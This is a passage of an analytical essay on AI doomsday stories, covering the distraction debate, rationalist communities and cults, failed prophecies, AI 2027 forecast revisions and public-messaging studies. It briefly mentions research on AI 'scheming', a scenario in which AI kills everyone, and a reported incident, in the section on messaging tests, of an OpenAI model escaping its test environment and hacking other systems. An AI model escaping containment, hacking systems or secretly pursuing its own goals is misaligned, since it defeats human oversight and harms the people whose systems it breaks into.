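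This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, at least over a few minutes. The participants saw the headlines once, in 2024, and the researchers did not test whether a warning has a different effect when it comes from the head of an AI company. More basically, the ratings do not measure how institutions divide limited resources. A person can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a newspaper has one front page, a foundation has a fixed budget and a legislature has limited time for debate. An editor who runs a story about extinction must leave out another story, even if no reader becomes less worried about bias. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language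 Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

The limited evidence on institutions is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, which followed the extinction statement by five months, also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, much more than its previous grant. But three of the four roundtables on risk at the British government's AI summit that November concerned subjects related to existential danger. None of this shows what officials and funders would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. To find out, researchers could track the news coverage, grants and hearings devoted to each kind of harm before and after a burst of warnings like the one that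 followed Coxon's resignation.

### Benefit without strategy

A company that makes smoke alarms gains when people worry about fires, but its managers may still be right about fires and may have gone into the business because they were worried. Similarly, Amodei can believe everything in his essay while it makes Anthropic look important to investors. He could even notice and welcome this benefit and still be sincere. Ball, one of the AI industry's harsher critics, thinks in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry's leaders cultivated a myth of their own genius and now seem to believe it.

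A company may also benefit from warnings without having planned to. The belief that AI will become enormously powerful gives someone a reason to fear it, a reason to start a company and a good story for investors. Warnings and funding would then rise together even if no investor cared about the warnings. This is the main weakness in arguments that rely on the timing of an essay and a funding round. The critics discussed here have not produced the kind of evidence needed to show strategy, such as a memo that recommends a warning because it will help raise money, or a pattern in which executives warn more before each round and less after it.

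Benefits may still keep the warnings going without a plan, through the reinforcement that Elster described. An executive who gets admiring coverage after one alarming interview may give another without thinking about why. The share sales that both companies were preparing in late 2026 may make this easier to study. Once a company's shares trade every day, researchers can compare their price just before and just after its chief executive warns of catastrophe, adjusting for the wider market. A regular rise would be direct evidence of a benefit, while the marketing explanation would be hard to sustain if the price fell and the executive kept giving warnings.

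## How do the stories hold communities together, and what happens when a date passes?

Many people who tell doomsday stories about AI have no company to promote. They more likely benefit from belonging to a group that shares the story and acts on it together. Merton thought the Hopi rain ceremony similarly strengthened its participants' sense of being a group. If a doomsday story includes a date, though, the group may later have to explain why the predicted event did not happen.

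### A task, a career ladder and a vocabulary

The rationalist community grew around the LessWrong forum and the Sequences, a series of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its members try to reason better, and many expect AI to cause human extinction unless people make heroic efforts to prevent it. Anyone who believes this has something urgent to do. Mike Blume, who lived in Benton House, the first rationalist group house, described this urgency in an interview for Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025). When he woke up tired, he would tell himself that the "lightcone" depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. In physics, an event's future light cone is everything it can affect, so he meant more or less the whole future.

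The same belief leads people to rank careers. Brennan points out that someone who expects everyone to die soon may see little value in nursing or writing novels. Safety research and AI policy rank highest, but places are scarce. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

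Members also learn a vocabulary. "Timelines" are estimates of how soon AGI will arrive. "Taking ideas seriously" means noticing what a belief implies and acting on it, and "agency" means pursuing one's goals even when that requires taking unusual steps or breaking rules. Outsiders are "normies", as in the headline of Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. That article contrasts "anti-AI normies", who celebrated the attack on Sam Altman's home, with "AI safety insiders", who condemned it.

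Some of the boundaries are formal. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher must win "significant trust" from existing members, and the moderators say that a job in the field is not enough. Surgeons also have jargon and entrance requirements, but the doomsday story adds a reason to rank other work lower, which is that it neglects the survival of the species. A surgeon can respect a novelist's work without making that judgment.

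### AI safety as an epistemic community

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how these practices fit together, in research that Ahmed presented at CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, and they examined four sites where its members build it. The first is online community-building through web forums and career advice, where a student who reads about AI risk can also find out which jobs might reduce it. The second is forecasting, which supplies dates and probabilities to plan around. The other two are safety research and prize competitions, in which sponsors pay for the best answers to questions they set.

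Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another. For example, someone might enter a competition, discuss the entry on a forum, meet an employer there and then write papers that other forum members read. Members also work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, which gives their ideas influence well beyond the group.

Ahmed and colleagues describe a single community, AI safety. They chose not to examine AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on present harms, in any depth, so they cannot show whether AI safety is more closed than its main rival or than other small fields. Their paper appeared in a special issue of *First Monday* on AI and power. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the introduction to that issue, which blames "a small cohort of industrialists" for limiting what people can say in computer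 science publications. Publication in this issue suggests that Ahmed and colleagues started from a critical position, though that is not evidence against their description.

People in the field mostly accept that it is insular but disagree about whether this is a fault. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told the publication Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said it was much easier to recruit someone he knew than to vet "a random person from the internet". David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, was more critical. In 2023 he listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities had given him for avoiding the usual machine learning venues, including that everyone they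 wanted to talk to already worked with them.

The doom story may therefore help to keep the group separate. To researchers who think superintelligence is two years away, a few months of peer review seems too long to wait. They then publish among friends, and fewer sceptics get a chance to question the two-year forecast. This would be the kind of feedback loop that Elster demanded, but Transformer's evidence only makes it plausible. Machine learning researchers of all kinds now rely on preprints, including those who don't fear extinction. It would help to know whether safety researchers who submit to outside venues revise their views more often than those who don't.

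Some researchers have warned about the danger themselves. In a paper quoted by Transformer, they compare current work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape language research of fifty years ago. They worry that a small, overlapping group of researchers who already expect dangerous AI may read too much into their results. They want better evidence because they take the risk seriously.

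The group is also becoming harder to describe as one community. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as half a dozen national institutes began funding a field that had depended largely on one donor. That donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is still large, having put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, and is the main funder of Transformer. But a civil servant at a national institute may do the same research as the people in Berkeley without sharing their houses, friendships or expectations.

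### Benton House, Leverage Research and the Zizians

Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people associated with several small groups in or near the rationalist community, and also spoke to people who remembered the community's early years. In Brennan's account, rationalist life is mostly mutual support and summer barbecues. But perhaps half a dozen groups developed very strange beliefs, and a few did serious harm.

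Benton House, whose purpose was to recruit talented young rationalists, asked a lot of its members and turned out well. Blume arrived depressed, lonely and unemployed, and he found that doing something important improved his mood and helped him get things done. He also thought nobody could keep it up forever without burning out. When Brennan asked people from groups like this what they did all day, they talked about learning to drive, getting a first programming job and helping someone immigrate.

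Leverage Research, an independent research organisation, spent much of its effort on a complete theory of psychology. Its researchers charted people's mental processes and practised "belief reporting", in which someone resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Someone briefly irritated with a partner might report not loving them and end the relationship. Later, some of the researchers decided that mental processes could spread between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor, but many came to believe that the occult had real power over the subconscious. Members had to work around colleagues' beliefs about demons even when deciding whose turn it was to buy groceries. Leverage eventually split into factions that fought each other with occult rituals.

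The Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists named after a blogger called Ziz, are the most notorious case. Brennan links them to six violent deaths and attributes the violence to an obscure version of decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, which held that one should always escalate when threatened. The usual argument for such views is that nobody gains by threatening an agent who never gives in. Brennan reports that members had argued for the theory seriously and coherently long before the violence. Maximilian Snyder, who allegedly murdered the main witness in a case against several Zizians, seems to have had little contact with Ziz beyond reading the blog. If so, it is hard to attribute his actions to pressure from a leader.

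Many academics who study abusive groups treat beliefs as secondary to isolation, threats and lack of sleep, but most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that their groups' beliefs were the main problem. Vulnerable members were also more likely to suffer and less able to leave, but Blume had been vulnerable too, so Brennan looks for the difference in what the groups did. Groups went well when members wrote for the public, learned to program, built things or otherwise dealt with the outside world, and badly when members spent hours analysing human psychology and one another. An outside task either works or fails, which gives people some check on their beliefs that they don't get from arguing for hours about what someone meant by a minor act.

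The best evidence for this comes from Leverage, where groups within the same organisation can be compared. Research groups with practical goals, such as one that developed a cryptocurrency, stayed closer to normal than groups that held marathon sessions on members' minds. But cause and effect may be partly reversed, since people already in distress may prefer to talk about their feelings, and a group falling apart will have more to argue about.

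Brennan's ten interviews cannot settle the matter. The sources included former partners, former clients and the father of a child's best friend, and these ties brought unusual candour but also loyalties. The Zizians have no former members to interview, and Brennan calls any account of their inner life "inherently speculative". The interviews also do not show how common such groups are among rationalists compared with other young people in the San Francisco Bay Area, where groups unconnected with AI also become absorbed in their members' psychology.

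The AI doom story contributed less to these disasters than one might expect. The harmful ideas were about minds, magic and threats. In Brennan's account, the fear of extinction contributes indirectly. It can make ordinary work seem pointless, but many people lack the skills for safety research, so they attach themselves to any project that looks as if it might help. Some are rejected repeatedly or move from one small grant to another, and the unlucky ones end up in an abusive group. Believing that the world is at stake can also make almost any demand seem justified. The leader of Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, persuaded some followers that he was a genius who would achieve fantastic things once he stopped being depressed, so curing his depression seemed worth any amount of their time and money.

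### The accelerationists' story

People who want AI built faster have their own group identity. "Effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a play on effective altruism, began on Twitter in 2022. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted as "Beff Jezos", and Andreessen's manifesto lists that account among its patron saints. In the group's story, the universe tends towards more intelligence and more use of energy, and people who help this along are on the side of life. Members call people who want to slow down "decels".

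Followers show their allegiance by adding "e/acc" to their usernames. This takes almost no effort, so it is much weaker evidence of commitment than moving into a group house or changing careers. We also have much less testimony about life among accelerationists, so we can only guess whether the story gives them what the mission gave Blume.

Rivalry probably helps both groups. Doomers warn that accelerationists may cause extinction, while accelerationists warn that doomers may prevent cures and abundance. If a promised breakthrough fails to arrive, an accelerationist can blame people who wanted to slow AI down. If a predicted disaster doesn't happen, a safety researcher can say that people prevented it by heeding the warnings. Either explanation could be true, but both would also let a group survive a wrong prediction. A similar excuse was central to the most famous study of a failed prophecy.

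### Dorothy Martin's flood

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, said that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December. She said flying saucers would rescue her followers before it came. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) describes what they saw.

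Festinger and his colleagues expected believers to respond to a failed prophecy by trying harder to convert others, under five conditions. The believers must hold the belief deeply, and must have done something for it that is hard to undo, such as giving up a job. The belief must be specific enough for events to refute it, and the believers must recognise that events have done so. Each believer must also have the support of other believers. Winning converts would ease the discomfort of having been wrong, which Festinger called cognitive dissonance.

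According to the book, no saucer came, and in the early hours of 21 December Martin received a new message saying that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. In the book's account, members who had avoided reporters now telephoned them with the news.

*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) argues that the story is false, using the psychologists' own notes from newly unsealed files in Festinger's papers. Part of the case is that the group sought recruits before the date. Charles Laughead, a doctor and Martin's leading follower, had published the prophecy in a magazine in September 1954 and announced a book of her teachings. Martin claimed that an alien had told her to "spread the news". The psychologists also classified similar events differently. When a cemetery plot salesman called at the house before the date and heard about the prophecy for over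 an hour, they treated the visit as part of a period of little recruitment. But they presented Martin's hour-and-a-half lecture to an air force sergeant on 18 December as an example of her technique for winning converts.

Kelly also found that the observers had influenced the group. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and told him he was the favourite son of God. After the saucers failed to appear, Riecken dismissed her first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed, and Riecken asked him for help with his doubts. Laughead replied with a speech about having given up too much to doubt. That speech later served as evidence for the theory. Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts had gone. Festinger noted that Martin "brightened up fantastically" and began to write the message about the cancelled flood.

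The group soon dissolved. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no sign of recruitment. Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She then spent many years channelling alien messages, and her followers published 24 volumes of her teachings, which contain no defence of the prophecy or of the message that explained its failure.

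This is strong evidence that the group did not become a lasting movement and that the psychologists interfered far more than they admitted. Other parts of the case are weaker. Kelly calls Martin's remark to the editor a recantation, but it could equally be another explanation for the failure, as could Laughead's suggestion that "our spirits" had been lifted instead. Kelly found no record that the Laugheads ever formally recanted. He also says the psychologists knew their own central claims were false. Their notes show that they knew about the earlier recruiting, but are weaker evidence of what they believed about the members' later convictions.

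### Do groups usually survive a failed date?

Scholars of new religions have often said that groups survive failed prophecies. Kelly (2025) argues in a companion paper, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, that most often the group ends, and that earlier reviews suffered from survivorship bias. Suppose 100 groups predict the end of the world, and 80 of them collapse within a month. Decades later, a historian finds all 20 survivors, because they have buildings and newsletters, but only 5 of the groups that collapsed. The survival rate among the groups found is 80 per cent (20 of 25), but the true rate is 20 per cent.

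The case studies had problems too. An influential 1985 review by J. Gordon Melton used five groups as examples of survival. According to Kelly, two of them fell apart immediately, one lost many of its members, and nobody can verify what happened to another.

Some groups do survive a failed date. *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) followed a Baha'i sect whose members entered fallout shelters on 29 April 1980, expecting a third of humanity to die within an hour. The sect still existed years later, though Balch had earlier found that the failure reduced its size, conviction and enthusiasm. Jehovah's Witnesses attached importance to 1914, 1918, 1925 and 1975 and remain a large religion. *How Prophecy Succeeds* argues that they use prophecy less to predict the future than to discern a divine plan in history, and that they changed their dates mostly because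 their understanding of biblical chronology had changed. Even so, two studies that Kelly cites found that failed dates hurt the Witnesses' recruitment.

Kelly's critics mostly defend the theory of dissonance and say less about Martin's group. The historian Aaron Gulyas said in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* that the focus on recruitment was narrow, because Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed. Kelly answers that belief in UFOs was common in their circle and did not depend on the flood, so only continuing to believe the prophecy or reinterpreting it would count. That is a fair test of what the 1956 book claimed. But Gulyas has a point about what holds people together, since the three kept studying alien messages with each other after giving up the date.

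The psychologist Cindy Harmon-Jones and a co-author reply in QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026) that dissonance theory never predicted that belief would always intensify or that the effect would last, and that thousands of experiments have tested the theory since. In one, Christians who accepted an article saying that Jesus was not the son of God later believed more firmly in his divinity. So dissonance may well be real in individuals over a short time, but that doesn't show that it can sustain a group for years.

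Kelly's most useful finding for AI is that groups that based a prophecy on a source many people already accepted, such as the Bible, did better after it failed than groups that relied on a leader's private revelations. AI forecasters mostly appeal to public test results and trends in computing, which sceptics accept as data even when they reject the conclusions. If religious groups are a guide, the AI safety community should therefore survive a wrong date much more easily than Martin's group did. The community's members also have salaries, research and friendships that do not depend on any predicted date.

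### Probabilities in place of a date

Most AI forecasters do not give a single date. Someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of AGI in 2027 is not proved wrong when 2027 passes without it, so Festinger's third and fourth conditions hardly apply. But the forecast can still be scored. The Brier score, a common method, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). If AGI does not arrive in 2027, a prophet who was certain it would scores 1, the worst possible score, and the forecaster who said 20 per cent scores 0.04.

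One missed year is weak evidence against a cautious forecaster, who can be judged fairly only on many predictions. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gives Anthropic some credit for naming a date, but wishes the company had made its prediction more precise and added intermediate predictions that people could check sooner. Redwood gave the prediction about a 6 per cent chance of coming true.

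*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, made many intermediate predictions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland wrote it with several colleagues. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. In one of the two endings, the AI kills everyone.

The year in the title caused confusion because the most likely year in a forecast can differ from the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 12 per cent in 2029 and 10 per cent in 2030, with the rest later. The most likely single year, or mode, is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50 per cent. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode, Lifland was rather loose about which one the title's year represented, saying that the team had tried to describe what they thought most likely on timelines,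 and that people could debate whether this meant "the median or the mode or whatever".

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the two men's median forecasts for when AGI will arrive, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It reconstructs some of the early figures from other statements.

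| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Neither Kokotajlo's nor Lifland's median forecast was 2027 when the scenario came out, but newspapers reported their later figures as a climbdown. The Irish Examiner headlined its article *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, although the article says the new forecast contains no guess about when AI may destroy humanity. AI Futures Project complained that several papers had exaggerated the change by comparing the old mode with a new median, and had presented Lifland's later estimates as Kokotajlo's. It also admitted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently.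 The papers made real errors, but the team should have expected people to remember 2027 after putting it in the scenario's title.

The forecasts then reversed direction, and in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) the medians for AGI were about a year and a half earlier. FutureSearch, a company that had contributed more cautious forecasts to the original project, says in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) that the project's authors drifted towards its position during 2025 and then moved abruptly back.

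### Honest updating and evasion

A forecaster who expects to say 2032 next year should say 2032 now. Because surprises can point to an earlier or a later date, an honest forecaster's revisions should go in both directions, and postponing the date every time it approaches is a sign of bias or evasion. Kokotajlo and Lifland do fairly well on this test. Between 2018 and the end of 2022, Kokotajlo brought his median date forward by more than forty years. He pushed it back by over three years during 2025, then brought it forward again within months.

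The reasons for a revision also matter, because outsiders can check only some of them. Part of the April 2026 revision rested on METR's measurements of the "time horizon" of AI systems, the length of task, in human working time, that they can complete at a given success rate. New models had kept to a fast trend, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4. Anyone can check that against the data. He also lowered the time horizon he thought AI would need to automate coding from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. On a steady trend, cutting the requirement to a third brings the date forward by about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months. He disclosed this change, but outsiders have no way to check whether his impression of the model justified it.

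By mid-2026, AI Futures Project was comparing its own scenario with events. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that AI was advancing at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. It also lists failures, such as a Chinese national AI project that had apparently not happened and a survey measure of public concern that had hardly changed. Few prophets have published a similar review of their predictions. Martin's followers, for example, left her prophecy out of 24 books.

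The same update also shows some habits to be wary of. The forecasters called the survey result their biggest error, then wondered whether they should have used a different measure, since AI did seem more prominent to them. Perhaps they should have, but people are most tempted to replace a measure just after it has gone against them. They also left some predictions for 2025 out of the evaluation, which makes the record incomplete. Kokotajlo was encouraged that three methods gave nearly the same date, but he had guessed the inputs to all three, and the authors concede in a note that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

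The forecasters have also made a larger change, to what they are forecasting. Their dates now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. They say they were unclear about this before and that the new version is more informative, which is reasonable. But if 2030 passes without AGI and governments have passed any significant regulation, the forecasters could say their prediction was never tested. They could prevent this by stating in advance how much delay they expect from each kind of rule.

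Ray Kurzweil, by contrast, has not changed his dates. In 1999 he predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029, and in 2005 he put the singularity in 2045. He repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024. Keeping a date for 25 years makes it easy to remember and hard to disown, and the progress of the past two years makes 2029 look far less eccentric than it once did. But keeping the same forecast through two decades of news about AI also suggests that the news had little influence on it. Kurzweil and his critics could still dispute the result in 2029 by loosening or tightening the definition of human intelligence.

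The hardest case to judge would be a doomsday that people claim to have prevented. Martin's message about the cancelled flood was such a claim, and so is the widely accepted view that repairs prevented a computer disaster in January 2000. Programmers could identify the lines of code that would have failed and run the old software to show it, whereas Martin's only evidence was that no flood came. If AI has killed nobody by the middle of the century, safety researchers who want the credit will need evidence like the programmers', such as a system that behaved dangerously in tests until a specific safeguard stopped it.

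## Do the stories move the public and governments to act?

People who expect AI to end the world need voters, officials or company heads to act to prevent it, and most of those people have never read LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is often discussed. A story can hold a small community together for years without changing any laws.

The sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford argued in 1988 that a movement's message has to name a problem and its cause, offer a remedy, and give people a reason to take part. Neighbours who oppose a data centre can do all this in a few sentences, by saying that the building will push up their electricity bills, that the county can refuse permission, and that the vote is next Tuesday.

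Warnings that AI could cause human extinction present the public with about the worst possible problem and a handful of companies to blame for it. But most people find it hard to picture how the disaster would happen, and the heads of some of those companies have signed the same warnings, which makes it less clear who is to blame.

The remedy is harder to offer. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) analyses a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and reports that the institute wants a global "off switch" for superintelligence. This would take an international agreement to halt or strictly limit development, which local government cannot provide. The message is weakest as a reason to take part, because someone who thinks survival depends on a treaty between the United States and China may be terrified and still see no point in going on a march.

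### Tests of the extinction message

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) try to explain why three years of prominent warnings had not produced a mass movement. They work for a European think tank (the Centre for Future Generations), an organization that studies public opinion on AI (the Seismic Foundation) and a campaign agency (Blue State). They accept that AI could cause extinction and want laws to prevent it, so they have no motive to play down the danger, though a campaign agency may well favor the conclusion that the public needs better campaigns.

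Part of Trippenbach and colleagues' evidence comes from Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" rose from a very low base to a peak when the 2023 extinction statement came out, and the British government's AI summit that November hardly affected them. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, and his family's lawsuit over his use of a chatbot. They concede that searches are a poor measure of sustained mobilisation, because search volumes jump with the news.

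The paper proposes three psychological barriers. People avoid reminders of death. They also underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and more than five-hundredfold in three, which few people would guess. And they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The paper takes all three from research on other subjects and has no experiments showing that they affect how people respond to AI.

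*The Day After*, a 1983 television drama about nuclear war, casts some doubt on the first barrier. It starkly reminded viewers of death, yet Trippenbach and colleagues count it as a success in moving public opinion. They explain the exception by saying that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. If they are right, people can face the thought of mass death when they have something to compare it with, and the lack of personal experience is probably the more important barrier.

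The researchers also tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best on average. Messages about children also did well, and their results were the most consistent. Existential risk came last overall. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six themes.

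This method is good at ranking messages but cannot show that the lowest one has no effect. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 would still have to call some of them the least compelling. Averages can also hide enthusiasts, whom a movement needs as well as people who only sign petitions. Suppose a message about jobs persuades 20 people in 100 to sign a petition, while one about extinction persuades only 5, but one of those 5 then spends every weekend organising. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge in a note that warnings of mortal danger moved the AI safety community to act, and suggest that its members are unusual.

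People may also be wrong about what would move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a trial of climate advertisements on 350,000 people. People said beforehand that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but urgent messages that told them what to do worked better in the trial.

In a British trial that measured behaviour more directly, participants who read about extinction were still the least willing to act. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder on the Effective Altruism Forum, Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults in March 2026 to read about different AI harms, then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on the index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition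 for AI regulation.

Jobs came top in the American test but well below environmental harms in the British one. The American focus groups may help to explain the difference. People cared deeply about their jobs but thought it was up to them to retrain, and rarely saw the problem as one for politicians. A widespread worry can therefore do little for a movement if it lacks the second of Snow and Benford's ingredients, a remedy that people can demand together.

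Other studies seem to contradict these results. In a small pilot by Wilson, people spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79 per cent said they were more concerned and 80 per cent said they were more in favour of federal regulation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard book talk on the subject. The audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and people who knew least about it beforehand changed their estimates most.

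Both studies measured beliefs and opinions, as did Hoes and Gilardi, who found that headlines about extinction made people more worried about it. Neither Wilson's readers nor the Harvard audience had to do anything. The Harvard audience was also far from typical, because it came to a talk on extinction and already put the risk at 50 per cent. The studies are consistent with the British trial if warnings of extinction change what people think more easily than what they do.

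Reports conflict on how many people hold the belief. Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at around 60 per cent in various polls, including Seismic's own. The forum essay says Seismic found that it had fallen from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. Different poll questions might explain the discrepancy, but until it is resolved, neither trend is a sound basis for a campaign strategy.

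Some evidence suggests that warnings of catastrophe work better at the end of a message than at the beginning. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which participants used dials to register their reactions to messages moment by moment. The most successful argument for safety rules began with jobs, data centres, children and privacy. It then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked into other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and turned to future catastrophes last. The argument worked with both conservative and liberal men and women. Because focus groups are small and dials don't measure whether people act, the idea is promising but not established.

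The escape matters because the American and British tests both took place before that summer. Until then, campaigners mostly had films and thought experiments to illustrate a loss of control. If unfamiliarity was the main obstacle, extinction messages should do better now. Researchers could check this by repeating the two tests.

Making the danger vivid may not be enough to move people to act. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes a randomised test in which people read such letters about climate change. The letters stirred emotions, but one from the reader's own future child did not work much better than one from a stranger, and the vividness did not lead to more action. The researchers cautiously suggest that putting contrasting outcomes in one message may make the good one seem less achievable. If so, stories in which AI leads to either paradise or ruin could make paradise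 seem less achievable, although nobody has tested this on AI.

### A book, a march and a month of videos

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that developers cannot choose what a superintelligence would want, because they grow AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece. In their view, a system with alien goals would use the world for its own purposes, and people would die as a result. They want governments to agree that nobody may build a superintelligence.

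The book was part of a change of strategy. Transformer reports that the Berkeley circle around the two men had for decades treated persuading the general public as a distraction. In February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices, and in March Soares spoke at a San Francisco protest called Stop the AI Race.

The protest drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office. Protesters demanded that company heads commit to pausing AI development if everyone else does too, which is a reasonable position but hard to turn into a slogan. One sign said "PAUSE IS DEMANDED if you aren't CONSISTENTLY CANDID", a reference to the OpenAI board's explanation for dismissing Sam Altman in 2023. A passer-by would need to know OpenAI's history to understand it.

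PauseAI, an international group that campaigns on extinction risk, had held its largest protest in London a month earlier, with about 300 people. The forum essay contrasts this with a petition that stopped a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town after more than 1,800 people signed it. The comparison is a little unfair, since signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a march. The townspeople could also get what they wanted from a local authority, while the marchers had no similar remedy available. That difference fits Snow and Benford's account.

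MIRI has also tried to reach people who would never read its essays. It helped fund Plz Don't Kill Us, a camp in Berkeley where nearly 60 online video makers lived for free in July 2026. Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us* reports that everyone had to post a video of at least 15 seconds each day, on any subject, or leave. The organisers hoped that some of the video makers would come to care about AI risk on their own and talk about it to audiences who already trusted them. One organiser also wanted connections with future celebrities, so that "if we ever need to call on them, then we can."

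Most of the videos attracted little attention. Avalon Warren, who had more than 1.3 million followers for posts about hair and fashion, made a video close to what the organisers had wanted, about the break-in at Hugging Face. The camp's most successful video about AI, by Avisha NessAiver, had more than 6 million views, but it debunked exaggerated claims about how much water data centres use. Complaints about water use bring many people to data-centre protests, so the video may have slightly weakened the camp's potential allies.

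Critics called the camp a fake grassroots movement. Marc Andreessen described "AI doomerism" as a Berkeley lifestyle grift paid for with dark money, although his firm had just finished an eight-week course for content creators. The organisers said they would welcome videos that argued against taking extinction seriously, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the camp's videos and found none. The participants may have been persuaded by good arguments, or may have wanted to please hosts they admired, as one organiser feared.

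The extinction story has probably lasted because its tellers and their colleagues believe it. Public mobilisation does not seem to explain its persistence, since people kept telling it even as marches stayed small and tests ranked it last. Some tellers have changed how they present it, as one would expect of people who want results. *Sign if you agree* (2026), a petition launched in August for a "Pro-Human AI Declaration", calls for human control, no concentration of power and accountability for companies, and none of its five headings mentions extinction.

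The story of AI catastrophe has moved politicians more than the public. According to the forum essay, a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used warnings of catastrophic risk to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. Legislators can propose laws, and thinking about unlikely disasters may be part of their job, so the message offers them a remedy and a sense of usefulness that most voters don't get from it.

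### Joining other people's campaigns

Trippenbach and colleagues propose starting with harms that people already care about, especially to jobs and children, and turning the resulting pressure into general rules. A law passed in response to suicides linked to chatbots might require developers to test models before release, submit to independent audits and accept liability. The same testing and auditing could later catch a model that was dangerous in other ways. They compare this strategy with environmental policy, where separate worries about air, wildlife and energy merged into a single cause.

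They identify two groups as good ones to start with, based on surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot, often protest, and are twice as likely as average to think AI could soon do almost all of their job. "World Guardians" are older and more affluent, and worry more about future generations than about their own work. Many less well-off respondents saw AI as one more part of an economy that works for others. *UK Compass*, which drew on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, quotes a former teacher in Lancashire who felt much the same: "It's for those people up there, it's not for us."

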